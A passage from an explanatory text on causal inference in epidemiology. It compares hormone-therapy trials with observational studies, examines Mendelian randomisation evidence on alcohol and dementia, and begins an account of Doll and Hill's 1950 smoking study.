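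The trial was due to run for 8.5 years. In May 2002, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years, its safety board recommended stopping because the breast cancer result had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. For coronary heart disease, the hazard ratio (the rate of events in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group) was 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. Per 10,000 women per year, the hormone group had seven more coronary events, eight more strokes, eight more blood clots in the lungs and eight more breast cancers, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. Deaths from all causes hardly differed between the groups.

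The evidence that hormones caused heart attacks is weaker than the evidence that they didn't prevent them. The 2002 interval starts at 1.02, so it only just excludes 1, and it isn't adjusted for the repeated checks on the data during the trial. When the investigators later added the remaining events from the treatment period, the coronary increase was no longer statistically significant. But even 1.02 is far above the 0.66 in the pooled studies.

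Two other trials also found no clear protection against heart attacks. An earlier one, HERS, gave the same combination or a placebo to 2,763 women who already had heart disease. In 1998 it reported no overall effect, although heart attacks seemed to increase in the first year. The Women's Health Initiative also tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy, and stopped that trial ahead of schedule in 2004. Strokes had increased, and the reduction in heart attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

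Guidelines stopped recommending hormone therapy to prevent heart disease. In US health surveys, the share of postmenopausal women using it fell from 29.5% in 2001–2002 to 4.7% in 2017–2020.

### Healthy users

The obvious explanation was confounding. Women who took hormones were generally younger and healthier than those who didn't, and more likely to look after themselves. They would probably have had fewer heart attacks even without the hormones, like the people in the first section who took a useless supplement. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-user effect. Researchers can adjust only for the differences that their questionnaires record.

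The results for stroke suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Among nurses taking oestrogen with progestin, Grodstein and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.45 for stroke, close to the trial's hazard ratio of 1.41. For coronary disease, the same combination had a relative risk of 0.64 among the nurses and a hazard ratio of 1.29 in the trial. The observational study was therefore nearly right about stroke and badly wrong about coronary disease, although both are diseases of the arteries and it used the same women and similar adjustments for each.

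Healthy habits should protect against both heart attack and stroke, since smoking, high blood pressure and inactivity raise the risk of each, though not equally. If the nurses on hormones were healthy enough to make a harmful or useless drug appear to cut heart attacks by a third, the drug should also have looked better for stroke in their study than in the trial. It seems more likely that something else was wrong with the comparison than that some unrecorded trait greatly affects the heart and hardly affects the brain.

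### When the clock starts

In a randomised trial, follow-up begins on the day patients are randomly assigned to a treatment. An observational study has no assignment day, so researchers have to choose when follow-up starts, and a bad choice can make a useless drug look very effective.

Suissa blames several of the hormone studies' results on **immortal time bias**, which arises when researchers count someone as treated before the treatment began. One study followed 1,098 women after heart bypass surgery and reported 62% lower mortality among 92 hormone users. But 50 of the 92 had started hormones after the operation. If a woman had surgery in 1972 and started hormones in 1982, the researchers counted the ten years in between as time on hormones, even though she had to survive them to be counted as a user.

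He shows the size of the problem with simplified figures from a study of steroid inhalers for lung disease. Users and non-users each had 9,000 person-years of follow-up, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users, a rate ratio of 0.71. If users waited an average of 45 days for their first prescription, about 1,500 of their person-years were untreated. Counting that time as non-use gives 1,000 deaths in 7,500 person-years for users and 1,400 in 10,500 for non-users. Both rates are then 13.3 per 100 person-years, so the apparent benefit disappears.

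This can't explain the Nurses' Health Study results, though. Grodstein and colleagues classified each nurse by the hormone use she reported at the start of a two-year period, so hormones she started later in that period didn't count. That rule created the opposite problem. If a nurse who had never used hormones began treatment a month after filling in her questionnaire and had a heart attack the following year, the analysis counted it as a heart attack in a never-user. If she reached the end of the two years without one, the analysis then counted her as a current user.

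The current users were therefore mostly women who had already completed their first months on hormones without a heart attack. Less than 8% of their follow-up was classified as under a year of use, and Grodstein and colleagues warned that even those women had typically been taking hormones for a year longer than recorded. They reported a relative risk of 0.40 for this category, but it was based on nine events.

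If hormones do most of their damage early, such a comparison can make them look beneficial. Suppose one group of 1,000 women takes hormones and another 1,000 don't. In each group, 100 women have fragile arteries, and only they have heart attacks. In the first two years, 40 women on hormones have a heart attack, compared with 20 in the other group. After that, hormones make no difference, and half of the remaining women with fragile arteries in each group have a heart attack, which is 30 women on hormones and 40 in the other group.

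| | On hormones | Not on hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the first two years | 40 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Later heart attacks, among women without an early one | 30 of 960 (3.1%) | 40 of 980 (4.1%) |
| Total | 70 | 60 |

A study that begins after two years will appear to show that hormones lower the risk by 23%, although they caused ten extra heart attacks and prevented none. This selection effect arises because the study includes only women who did not have an early heart attack, which leaves fewer fragile women in the hormone group.

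### Treating the nurses' records as a series of trials

*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the nurses' records, copying the trial's design as closely as possible. Epidemiologists now call this approach **target trial emulation**. Researchers first describe the randomised trial that would answer their question, including who could enter, what they would take and when follow-up would start. They then look for the same comparison in existing data.

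Hernán and colleagues treated the study as a sequence of small trials. For each trial, they divided the women who would have been eligible at that point into those who started oestrogen with progestin and those who didn't. They compared the two groups by intention to treat, so a woman who started hormones counted as a starter even if she later stopped taking them.

Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data by comparing women who were starting hormones with women who weren't, instead of comparing established users with never-users. The hazard ratio for coronary disease was 1.42 in the first two years (confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). The early increase alone could be due to chance, but the trials had found one as well. The interval for the whole follow-up excludes the 0.64 that Grodstein and colleagues had found for the same combination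 of hormones. Most of the supposed protection disappeared because of the new comparison, without any more detailed information about the nurses.

They also estimated the effect of continuing the treatment. They counted only the time during which women stayed on or off hormones, as they had started, and gave extra weight to those who resembled the women who had changed. This method, inverse probability weighting, depends on having recorded why women changed. The ratio became 1.61 for the first two years and 0.98 overall.

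Vandenbroucke (2009), in *The HRT controversy*, thought this settled the dispute. He argued that the designs had never really disagreed, and that the original analyses had gone wrong by ignoring how the effect changed over time. The Women's Health Initiative had also run an observational study alongside its trials, and a re-analysis of that study by time since starting therapy showed the same early rise and later fall. Vandenbroucke left open whether the later fall is a true benefit or occurs only because the most vulnerable women have already had their heart attacks, as in the table above, and these data can't distinguish the two.

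He gave the observational studies on breast cancer too much credit. They had linked oestrogen alone to a higher risk, but the trial had not. He accepted a re-analysis that found a slight increase once it allowed for the gap between menopause and treatment. Longer follow-up of the trial, the Women's Health Initiative, has instead found significantly fewer breast cancers among women assigned to oestrogen alone, and fewer deaths from breast cancer after 20 years.

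Another reason for caution is that Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result before they began. An epidemiologist could defend their choices without knowing that result, but few people had looked for an early rise in heart attacks among healthy women until randomised trials found one. Vandenbroucke himself accepted that without the trials, medicine would have reached a different view of hormones.

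### The timing hypothesis

The average woman in the trial was 63, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, traces the **timing hypothesis** to later analyses of younger women in the trial. It holds that hormones protect the heart if a woman starts them around the menopause, while her arteries are still healthy, and may harm it if she starts much later. This would explain why hormones looked so much better in the observational studies, where most users had started young, than in the trial.

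The nurses' records give some support to the idea that the effect of hormone therapy depends on how soon after menopause a woman starts it. Hernán and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. Among women who kept to the treatment, the ratios were 0.54 and 1.20, though the interval around 0.54 ran from 0.19 to 1.51. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, pooled the randomised trials and found a ratio of 0.74 for heart attacks among early starters and 1.00 among late starters. The interval for early starters was 0.50 to 1.11, which is consistent with anything from a halving of the risk to a small increase. For the broader category of coronary heart disease, the two groups barely differed (0.94 and 1.00).

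The trial's investigators accept part of the hypothesis. Women who start hormones young do have a low risk of harm, but mainly because young women have few heart attacks. Among nurses who never took hormones, the yearly rate of major coronary events was 114 per 100,000 at ages 50 to 54 and 308 at ages 65 to 75. If hormones raised both rates by 29%, they would cause 33 extra events per 100,000 a year among the younger women and 89 among the older ones, even if they affected the arteries of both groups in the same way. In the combined-hormone trial, the relative effect on heart disease did not differ significantly by age. The oestrogen-only trial is better evidence for the hypothesis, since women in their fifties did significantly better than older women on heart attacks and deaths.

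The investigators reject the further claim that a woman who starts young and continues for decades will be protected in old age. Their trials gave hormones for only five to seven years. Women who take hormones for 20 years by choice have decided to start, tolerated them, stayed well enough to continue and survived, so comparing them with non-users reintroduces every bias described so far. A trial would need very many women to take their assigned tablets for decades, which the investigators consider impossible. The hypothesis could be true, especially for oestrogen alone, but the evidence is too weak to justify prescribing hormones to prevent heart disease.

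### How often observational results match trials

Hormone therapy is a famous case of disagreement between trials and observational studies, and famous cases are not a representative sample. Kim and colleagues pooled 26 reports of randomised trials and 47 observational studies of hormones published since 2000. Both the trials and the observational studies found more blood clots among women taking hormones. For heart attacks, the trials gave a ratio of 1.04 and the observational studies 0.79. However, women in the trials were typically three years older and more often ill at the start, which could explain part of the gap.

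Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, compared more of the Nurses' Health Study's findings with randomised trials. They counted two results as agreeing if they differed by no more than 0.15. The results agreed in 6 of 24 comparisons for breast cancer, 2 of 19 for heart disease and 1 of 5 for osteoporosis. When they disagreed, the observational result was usually more favourable. These counts somewhat overstate the study's failure, because many of the paired results were about different questions. One pair, for instance, compared calcium from dairy food in younger women with calcium tablets, and many of the heart disease comparisons were about hormones.

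A trial of calcium and vitamin D within the Women's Health Initiative allowed a fairer test. It assigned 36,282 women to supplements or a placebo, but let women in both groups keep taking any supplements of their own. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (Bolland, Grey and colleagues, 2015) could therefore estimate the effect in two ways. Among women who took no supplements of their own, the randomised estimate compared those assigned to supplements with those assigned to the placebo. The observational estimate compared women in the placebo group who took their own supplements with those who didn't. Both estimates drew on the same clinics, years and methods of diagnosis.

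They adjusted the observational estimate in several ways. The most elaborate used a propensity score, which is each woman's estimated probability of taking supplements given her recorded characteristics. A computer chose 52 of 478 variables to calculate it, and the researchers then paired each user with a non-user who had a similar score. The hazard ratios were:

| Outcome | Randomised | Observational, unadjusted | Observational, paired | Judged to agree |
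|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.90 | No |
| Stroke | 1.15 | 0.97 | 0.98 | No |
| Death | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | Yes |
| All fractures | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 | Yes |
| Hip fracture | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Breast cancer | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.05 | No |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Any cancer | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Yes |

Five of the eight outcomes agreed. Pairing didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to the randomised ones, and for heart attacks it moved the estimate further away. But both the agreements and the disagreements are less clear than they look. The randomised interval for heart attacks was 0.97 to 1.48, so chance could account for much of the gap. For cancer as a whole, the randomised estimate showed a statistically significant 14% reduction and the paired estimate almost none, yet the two count as agreeing under the 0.15 rule.

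More recent comparisons are much larger, and they reach opposite conclusions. RCT-DUPLICATE, reported by Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), used US insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. The correlation between the tr
ials' results and the database results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the claims data could reproduce closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although the researchers made this division after seeing the results. A high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement, because it would be just as high if every database estimate were too favourable by the same amount. About two-thirds of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's confidence interval, which is a more direct measure of agreement.

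Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer had far less success with advertising in *Close Enough?* (2023). They took 663 Facebook experiments that had randomly assigned who could see an advert, set the random assignment aside, and tried to recover the effect by comparing people who saw the advert with people who didn't. They adjusted for differences between the two groups using more than 5,000 facts about each user and flexible machine-learning methods. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase in the rate due to the advert was 5% in the experiments, but 24% according to the better of their two methods.

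The difference probably comes from how people came to be treated. RCT-DUPLICATE mostly compared people starting one drug with people starting another, and a doctor choosing between two similar drugs often has no strong reason to prefer either. Facebook's software shows adverts to the people it expects to respond, many of whom would have bought the product anyway, and even adjusting for 5,000 variables didn't correct for that selection. The early hormone studies resembled the Facebook case because they compared women who had sought a treatment with women who had not.

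### The dispute over the boxed warning

After the 2002 result, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required every menopausal hormone product to carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The requirement covered vaginal creams and skin patches, although the trials had tested only tablets. In November 2025 the agency announced that it would remove most of these warnings.

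An expert panel had already argued for hormone therapy in July 2025, relying heavily on the timing hypothesis and on the low number of harms among women in their fifties. The trial's investigators replied that the figures for younger women were correct but selective, since they included the reductions in fractures and diabetes but left out the increases in gallbladder disease and urinary incontinence. Panel members had also played down the risk of breast cancer. The investigators answered that oestrogen with progestin had increased this risk at all ages, and by 36% after 20 years among women who had entered the trial before 60.

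The panel also heard that avoiding oestrogen had killed 50,000 women over ten years. That figure comes from multiplying the fall in hormone use by a difference in death rates among women in their fifties in the oestrogen-only trial. The difference was not statistically significant.

Confounding also affected a Finnish observational study, which found more deaths from heart disease and stroke among women who stopped hormones than among those who continued. Some women stop because they fall ill. In the Women's Health Initiative, everyone stopped their tablets when the trial ended, whatever their health, and the risk of heart attack then fell among women who had been taking oestrogen with progestin.

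The investigators have long regarded short-term use for hot flushes as reasonable in younger women, and they asked the FDA to reconsider whether results from tablets should apply to vaginal products. They took no position on the warning itself but objected to the FDA's evidence for removing it. In *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (2025), they wrote that no similarly large trial since theirs had changed the balance of risks and benefits for tablets. Jacques Rossouw, who had helped lead the trial, added in December that the FDA's published case reminded him of the years before the trial, when small observational studies suggested all kinds of benefits.

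In February 2026, former members of the trial's safety board argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that the FDA should have consulted a formal advisory committee. The agency approved new labels for six products that month and for three oestrogen patches on 30 October. The new labels no longer mention cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or dementia in the boxed warning, but they still warn about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer further down, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026). By then, 29 companies had proposed changes, so about 20 more may follow.

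The US health department said the October decision resulted from a further review of the scientific literature. The FDA again convened no advisory committee, and officials told reporters that they could supply the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers could now overlook the risk. No large randomised trial has tested the patches, so there is little evidence to review on either side.

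## Alcohol and dementia: reverse causation and genetic evidence

Light drinkers tend to develop dementia less often than people who don't drink. A 2026 review, *Alcohol-Induced Dysregulation of Hydrogen Sulfide Signaling in Alzheimer’s Disease*, traces this finding to early population studies in which people who had one to three drinks a day had a particularly low risk. Heavy drinkers have a high risk, so a graph of dementia risk against alcohol intake is U-shaped.

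The curve may not show cause and effect, so a non-drinker might not protect their brain by taking up wine. Light drinkers are often richer and better educated than abstainers, so the healthy-user effect from the hormone studies may apply here too. Reverse causation is also possible, because dementia can change how much people drink.

### How illness can produce the curve

Dementia develops slowly, and people may change their habits years before a doctor diagnoses it. Someone who is becoming forgetful may stop drinking because they go out less or lose interest in alcohol. If researchers ask about drinking at that point, they record a non-drinker who is later diagnosed with dementia. Leaving out people who already have a diagnosis doesn't solve this, because the decline starts before the diagnosis.

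Former heavy drinkers cause a related problem. Many people give up alcohol because their health is failing, and epidemiologists call them **sick quitters**. A questionnaire that covers only current drinking puts them in the same group as lifelong abstainers.

Suppose light drinking has no effect on dementia, and 5% of light drinkers and 5% of lifelong abstainers will develop it in the next ten years. Researchers also count 100 former heavy drinkers as non-drinkers, and 20 of them will develop dementia. Ten of the light drinkers who will develop dementia have already stopped drinking when the study begins.

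| Future dementia cases | Light drinkers | Non-drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Light drinkers and lifelong abstainers only | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
| With 100 former heavy drinkers added | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 70 of 1,100 (6.4%) |
| After ten people in early decline stop drinking | 40 of 990 (4.0%) | 80 of 1,110 (7.2%) |

Light drinkers now appear to have a 44% lower risk, although their drinking protected nobody.

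### Veterans and volunteers

*Alcohol Use and Risk of Dementia in Diverse Populations* (Topiwala, Levey and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects in two large cohorts. The Million Veteran Program has recruited US veterans since 2011, and UK Biobank recruited British volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. The analysis covered 559,559 people without dementia at the start. Of these, 14,540 developed dementia: 10,564 in the US cohort, over an average follow-up of 4.3 years, and 3,976 in the British cohort, over an average of 12.4 years.

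Because some non-drinkers had quit due to illness, Topiwala and colleagues used light drinkers, who had fewer than seven drinks a week, as the comparison group. They adjusted for age, sex, income, education, smoking and body mass index, among other things. The hazard ratio for dementia was 1.41 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.74) for people who had more than 40 drinks a week, and 1.51 (1.42 to 1.60) for people diagnosed with alcohol use disorder. Non-drinkers also had a higher risk than light drinkers, so the relationship was again U-shaped. In UK Biobank, though not among the veterans, people who had 7 to 14 drinks a week had an even lower risk than light drinkers.

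The veterans' medical records often contained several scores from AUDIT-C, a three-question screening test that rates drinking from 0 to 12. Most drinkers cut down as they got older, but those who later received a dementia diagnosis cut down faster (p = 0.0003). The difference was larger among people whose first score was high. Early dementia may have made them drink less, or another illness, such as heart disease, could have led to both the dementia and the drop in drinking. Either way, their low intake shortly before the diagnosis doesn't reliably show how much they drank earlier.

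The association also depended on when the veterans reported their drinking. Topiwala and colleagues compared the first record, made on average about nine years before diagnosis, with the enrolment survey, made about four years before. In the later data, heavy drinking looked less harmful and 7 to 14 drinks a week looked protective, with a hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97). One would expect this if people in early decline were drinking less and so leaving these groups. However, the first record came from AUDIT-C and the later one from a questionnaire, so the change of method may explain some of the difference.

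Cutting down can't explain the whole curve. UK Biobank asked non-drinkers whether they had ever drunk, and those who said they never had were also more likely to develop dementia than light drinkers. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, raised this objection in comments on the study for the Science Media Centre (2025). Topiwala and colleagues suspect confounding that their adjustments didn't fully remove. In UK Biobank, 42% of never-drinkers had a household income below £18,000, compared with 21% of light drinkers and 16% of people who had 7 to 14 drinks a week. Adjusting for broad income bands leaves income differences within each band. Some self-described never-drinkers may also have forgotten or denied that they once drank.

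### Genes as a substitute for a coin toss

A randomised trial would have to make people drink or abstain for decades. **Mendelian randomisation** uses inherited gene variants instead of random assignment. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random. Early dementia can't change a person's inherited variants, which are set at conception.

Some gene variants affect how much people drink. The liver turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then into acetate. Pechkovsky, Kershengoltz and colleagues (2026), in *Alcohol consumption*, describe a variant of the gene ADH1B that speeds up the first step and a variant of ALDH2 that slows down the second. Either variant can make acetaldehyde build up after even moderate drinking, causing flushing, nausea and a racing heart. Carriers therefore tend to drink less, rather as if a trial had assigned them to do so from birth.

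Bouajila, Domenighetti and colleagues (2024), in *Alcohol consumption and its association with cancer, cardiovascular, liver and brain diseases*, reviewed 70 studies that used this method. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Relevance:** the variant is associated with drinking. Researchers can check this directly.
- **Independence:** the variant is unrelated to anything that confounds drinking and dementia. Inheritance is random among children of the same parents, but a variant can be more common in one ancestral group than in another, and the groups may also differ in wealth or medical care. Researchers therefore compare people of similar ancestry.
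- **Exclusion restriction:** the variant affects dementia only through drinking. Researchers can look for signs that this is false, but they can't prove that it is true.

If all three hold, the effect of drinking is a simple ratio. Suppose that 50,000 carriers of a variant have five drinks a week on average and 50,000 non-carriers have seven. Over their lifetimes, 9.6% of the carriers and 10.0% of the non-carriers develop dementia. Then

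$$\text{effect of drinking}=\frac{\text{difference in dementia}}{\text{difference in drinking}}=\frac{9.6-10.0}{5-7}=0.2$$

The two groups should have the same mix of rich and poor people, so only the difference of two weekly drinks can account for the 0.4-percentage-point gap in risk. Each extra weekly drink therefore adds 0.2 points. Sick quitters don't distort the result either, because everyone stays in the group their genes put them in, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

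However, the method needs a huge number of people. Even with 100,000 people in this example, the estimate of 0.2 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.38 from chance alone.

### The genetic result

A single variant usually explains very little of the variation in drinking, so Topiwala and colleagues used 641 variants associated with drinks per week. They calculated a ratio for each variant, then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For the dementia figures, they compared the genes of 25,473 veterans of European ancestry who had dementia with those of 425,844 who didn't. The drinking figures came from other large genetic studies, which brought the total to 2.4 million people.

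The odds ratio for dementia was 1.15 (1.03 to 1.27) for each standard deviation of the logarithm of drinks per week. The odds are the chance of getting dementia divided by the chance of not getting it, so for someone with a 10% risk, an odds ratio of 1.15 means a risk of 11.3%. One standard deviation is about a tripling of drinks, from one a week to three or from five to 16, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiples. The journal publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Even light drinking could increase dementia risk, large study suggests* (2025), attributed the 15% to "an extra 1-3 drinks a week", which greatly exaggerates the effect for anyone who already has five.

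Topiwala and colleagues also estimated that doubling the prevalence of alcohol use disorder would raise the odds of dementia by 16% (3% to 30%). They concluded that reducing the disorder could lower the incidence of dementia by up to 16%. But by their estimate, halving the disorder's prevalence would lower the odds of dementia by about 14%, since 1 ÷ 1.16 is 0.86.

Both intervals begin at 1.03, so a modest failure of the assumptions could be enough to produce the whole effect.

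### Variants with other effects

The ALDH2 variant shows how the exclusion restriction can fail. Carriers drink less, but those who do drink are exposed to more acetaldehyde, and Pechkovsky and colleagues report that this greatly increases their risk of cancer of the oesophagus. The variant therefore changes both how much people drink and how much harm each drink does. Dividing the difference in cancer risk by the difference in drinking would give a misleading estimate of alcohol's effect on this cancer.

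Nobody knows how most of the 641 variants work. Some may influence impulsiveness or schooling, which could affect dementia without involving alcohol. In the example above, if the variant also raised the risk of dementia by 0.4 points in some other way, carriers and non-carriers would both have a 10% risk and alcohol would seem harmless. If it instead lowered the risk by a further 0.4 points, alcohol would seem twice as harmful as it is.

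Topiwala and colleagues found signs of such side effects among the variants for drinks per week. The result remained after they removed the variants with outlying ratios. Adjusting for genetic links with smoking or cannabis use didn't remove the association with alcohol use disorder, but adjusting for post-traumatic stress disorder weakened it. This weakening matters in a study of veterans because trauma might lead to both heavy drinking and dementia. These checks work best when only some variants have side effects, or when the side effects roughly cancel out. They could miss a problem that pushed most variants in the same direction.

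Wang and Morrison (2026), in *Widespread genetic effect heterogeneity impacts bias and power in nonlinear Mendelian randomization*, tested the method on age, which alcohol can't affect. Using a standard analysis in UK Biobank, they found an "effect" of drinking on age with a p-value of 0.04. This could easily be chance, but they suggest it might also come from differences in ancestry that their adjustments missed.

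### Weak variants and early deaths

Variants that barely affect drinking cause a different problem, because dividing by their small effect on drinking magnifies chance differences in dementia. If the variant in the example changed drinking by 0.1 drinks a week instead of two, a chance difference of 0.2 points in dementia would become an estimated effect of two points per weekly drink.

*Alcohol consumption and cognitive performance*, an earlier study of more than 34,000 European adults, had this difficulty. It relied on the ADH1B variant alone, which explained 0.1% of the variation in whether people drank. Drinkers scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than non-drinkers on a test of immediate word recall. The genetic analysis instead estimated that drinking lowered scores by 0.74 standard deviations, with an interval from 1.88 lower to 0.41 higher. That range includes a large benefit, no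 effect and a severe loss of memory, so the result is consistent with almost any claim about drinking and recall. Yet the variant's F-statistic, which measures how clearly it predicts the exposure, was 47. Researchers commonly treat anything above 10 as adequate, a rule that Topiwala and colleagues call misleading.

Early deaths could also distort the result. Most kinds of dementia develop in old age, and heavy drinking kills some people before then. Those who inherited a tendency to drink and still lived long enough to join a study may be unusually healthy in other ways, which would make the genetic variants linked to drinking look safer than they are. So this bias seems more likely to hide harm from alcohol than to create a false appearance of it. In the observational analysis, allowing for deaths made little difference.

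### Earlier null results for Alzheimer's disease

Five earlier Mendelian randomisation studies had found no effect of alcohol on late-onset Alzheimer's disease, in either direction. Topiwala and colleagues offer two explanations: the earlier studies were too small, and alcohol may mainly cause other kinds of dementia. Size is probably only part of the answer. *Modifiable pathways in Alzheimer's disease* (Larsson, Traylor and colleagues, 2017), which used the method to screen possible causes of the disease, already had 17,008 cases and 37,154 controls. The veterans' data contained only about 50% more cases, though far more controls.

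The second explanation implies that drinking raises the other kinds of dementia by a larger percentage than it raises the total. *Prevention of cognitive decline and dementia* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60% to 80% of dementia. If tripling one's drinking raised total dementia by 15% without affecting Alzheimer's, it would have to raise the other kinds by 38% to 75%. If the true increase in the total were 3%, at the bottom of the interval, the other kinds would have to rise by only 8% to 15%. The old and new results are therefore compatible, but the evidence of harm is weakest for Alzheimer's, the most common form of dementia.

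### Is there a safe amount?

An average effect can't show whether light drinking is harmful. If one drink a day were slightly protective and five were very harmful, drinking could still increase risk on average. Topiwala and colleagues therefore estimated the effect at five levels of drinking in 313,873 veterans of European ancestry, 16,932 of whom had dementia.

They couldn't just sort the veterans by how much they drank. Someone who drinks little despite having many variants for heavy drinking probably has another reason to drink little, such as poor health. So among light drinkers, the variants would be correlated with poor health, even though the two are unrelated in the whole population. This is the collider problem from the college admissions example. Burgess (2024), a co-author of the dementia study, warns in *Towards more reliable non-linear Mendelian randomization investigations*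 that sorting people this way can undo the random assignment.

That study used a workaround called the **doubly-ranked method**, which *Non-linear Mendelian randomization* (Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests. Researchers sort people by genetic score and divide them into small groups with nearly the same score. Within each group, they rank people by how much they actually drink. The lightest drinker from every group goes into the first stratum, the next lightest into the second, and so on. Every stratum then covers the full range of genetic scores, and researchers calculate a separate ratio for each one.

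Topiwala and colleagues found that the estimated risk rose across the whole range of intake, with no dip. In the stratum that averaged 12 drinks a week, the odds ratio was 1.09 (1.04 to 1.15). A curve did not fit significantly better than a straight line (p = 0.8). This doesn't rule out a curve, and they acknowledge that their estimates are less precise at low intakes.

The method also assumes that a person's rank by alcohol intake would be the same whatever their genes. This can fail when a variant affects some people more than others. For example, a variant that encourages drinking may make no difference to someone who is too ill to drink. Hamilton and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in whom the exposure had no effect on the outcome, but the strength of the genetic effect depended on a confounder. The overall estimate was close to zero, but the estimates within strata wrongly suggested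 that the exposure raised the outcome in the lower strata and reduced it in the higher ones. When they reversed the direction of the dependence, the false curve reversed too.

False curves have misled researchers studying other exposures. In *Challenges in undertaking non-linear Mendelian randomization*, Wade, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) rejected a J-shaped relationship between body mass index and mortality that they had previously published.

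For alcohol, the evidence is mixed. Wang and Morrison found very strong signs in UK Biobank that the variants affect some people's drinking more than others'. But when they tested the doubly-ranked method by estimating effects on age, it gave a false positive for body mass index and none for alcohol. Topiwala and colleagues ran similar checks on age and sex among the veterans and also found no false effects. These results are reassuring, but they can't rule out a bias that affects dementia and not age. More robust methods exist, but Wang and Morrison found them too imprecise to show the shape of a curve.

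Hamilton and colleagues suggest comparing groups that drink very different amounts, such as men and women or people in different regions. How much people drink doesn't determine which of these groups they belong to, so the comparison avoids the collider problem. One study the researchers cite used this approach and found that alcohol harmed the heart and circulation at every level of drinking.

### Responses to the study

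The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the genetic results suggested that "any level of alcohol consumption increases the risk of dementia". The abstract of the journal paper, *Alcohol use and risk of dementia in diverse populations* (2026), is more cautious. It concludes that any level "may contribute" to the risk, and that people cutting down on alcohol in early dementia could explain "in part" why light drinkers appeared to do better.

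The statistician David Spiegelhalter called the reporting misleading, because the risk rose with genetically predicted drinking and not with what people actually drank. Topiwala and colleagues did use reported drinking to sort the veterans into strata. But he is right that nobody observed dementia rising steadily with actual drinking, since abstainers in the observational data had a higher risk of dementia than light drinkers. Bouajila and colleagues had already warned that the genetic variants don't reliably separate abstainers from light and moderate drinkers, which makes it hard to tell a U-shaped relationship from a linear one.

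The study gives good reason not to drink as a way to protect one's brain, and reasonable grounds for thinking that more alcohol means more dementia on average. The claim that even one or two drinks a week add risk depends mostly on extending the trend into the range where the data are weakest. Spires-Jones thought that neither part of the study could prove that alcohol causes dementia, but pointed out alcohol is directly toxic to neurons, which makes a harmful effect more believable.

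Reviewers still disagreed in 2026. In May, Dominguez and colleagues called the evidence on alcohol and dementia mixed and still under debate, but in September, Pechkovsky and colleagues accepted the genetic finding.

The genetic variants influence drinking throughout adult life, so the estimate reflects decades of slightly heavier or lighter drinking. Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't show how much a 60-year-old would gain by giving up alcohol now. Stopping late might bring only part of the benefit.

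## Smoking and lung cancer: establishing a cause without a randomised trial

Nobody has run a randomised trial of whether smoking causes lung cancer, because researchers would have to make some teenagers smoke for decades. Researchers in the 1950s also lacked the kind of genetic data used to study alcohol and dementia. They still settled the question, despite opposition from Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had made random assignment standard in agriculture.

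Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained part of the rise, and the main proposed causes of the rest were tobacco and polluted air. Cigarette smoking and traffic had both increased over the same years, but so had many other things, and Yule had already shown that two trends can correlate strongly without one causing the other.

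### The hospital study of 1950

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill reported a case-control study, which starts with people who have a disease and people who don't, and compares their pasts. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

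Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. Among women, the figures were 19 of 60 and 32 of 60. A case-control study can't measure anyone's risk directly, because the researchers decide how many sick people to include, so it measures the odds ratio instead. For the men, this is (647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27), or about 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, but this figure is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer. Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

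The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, so they might have recorded more smoking where they expected it. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If expectations had inflated the records, these patients would also have appeared to be heavy smokers. But their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

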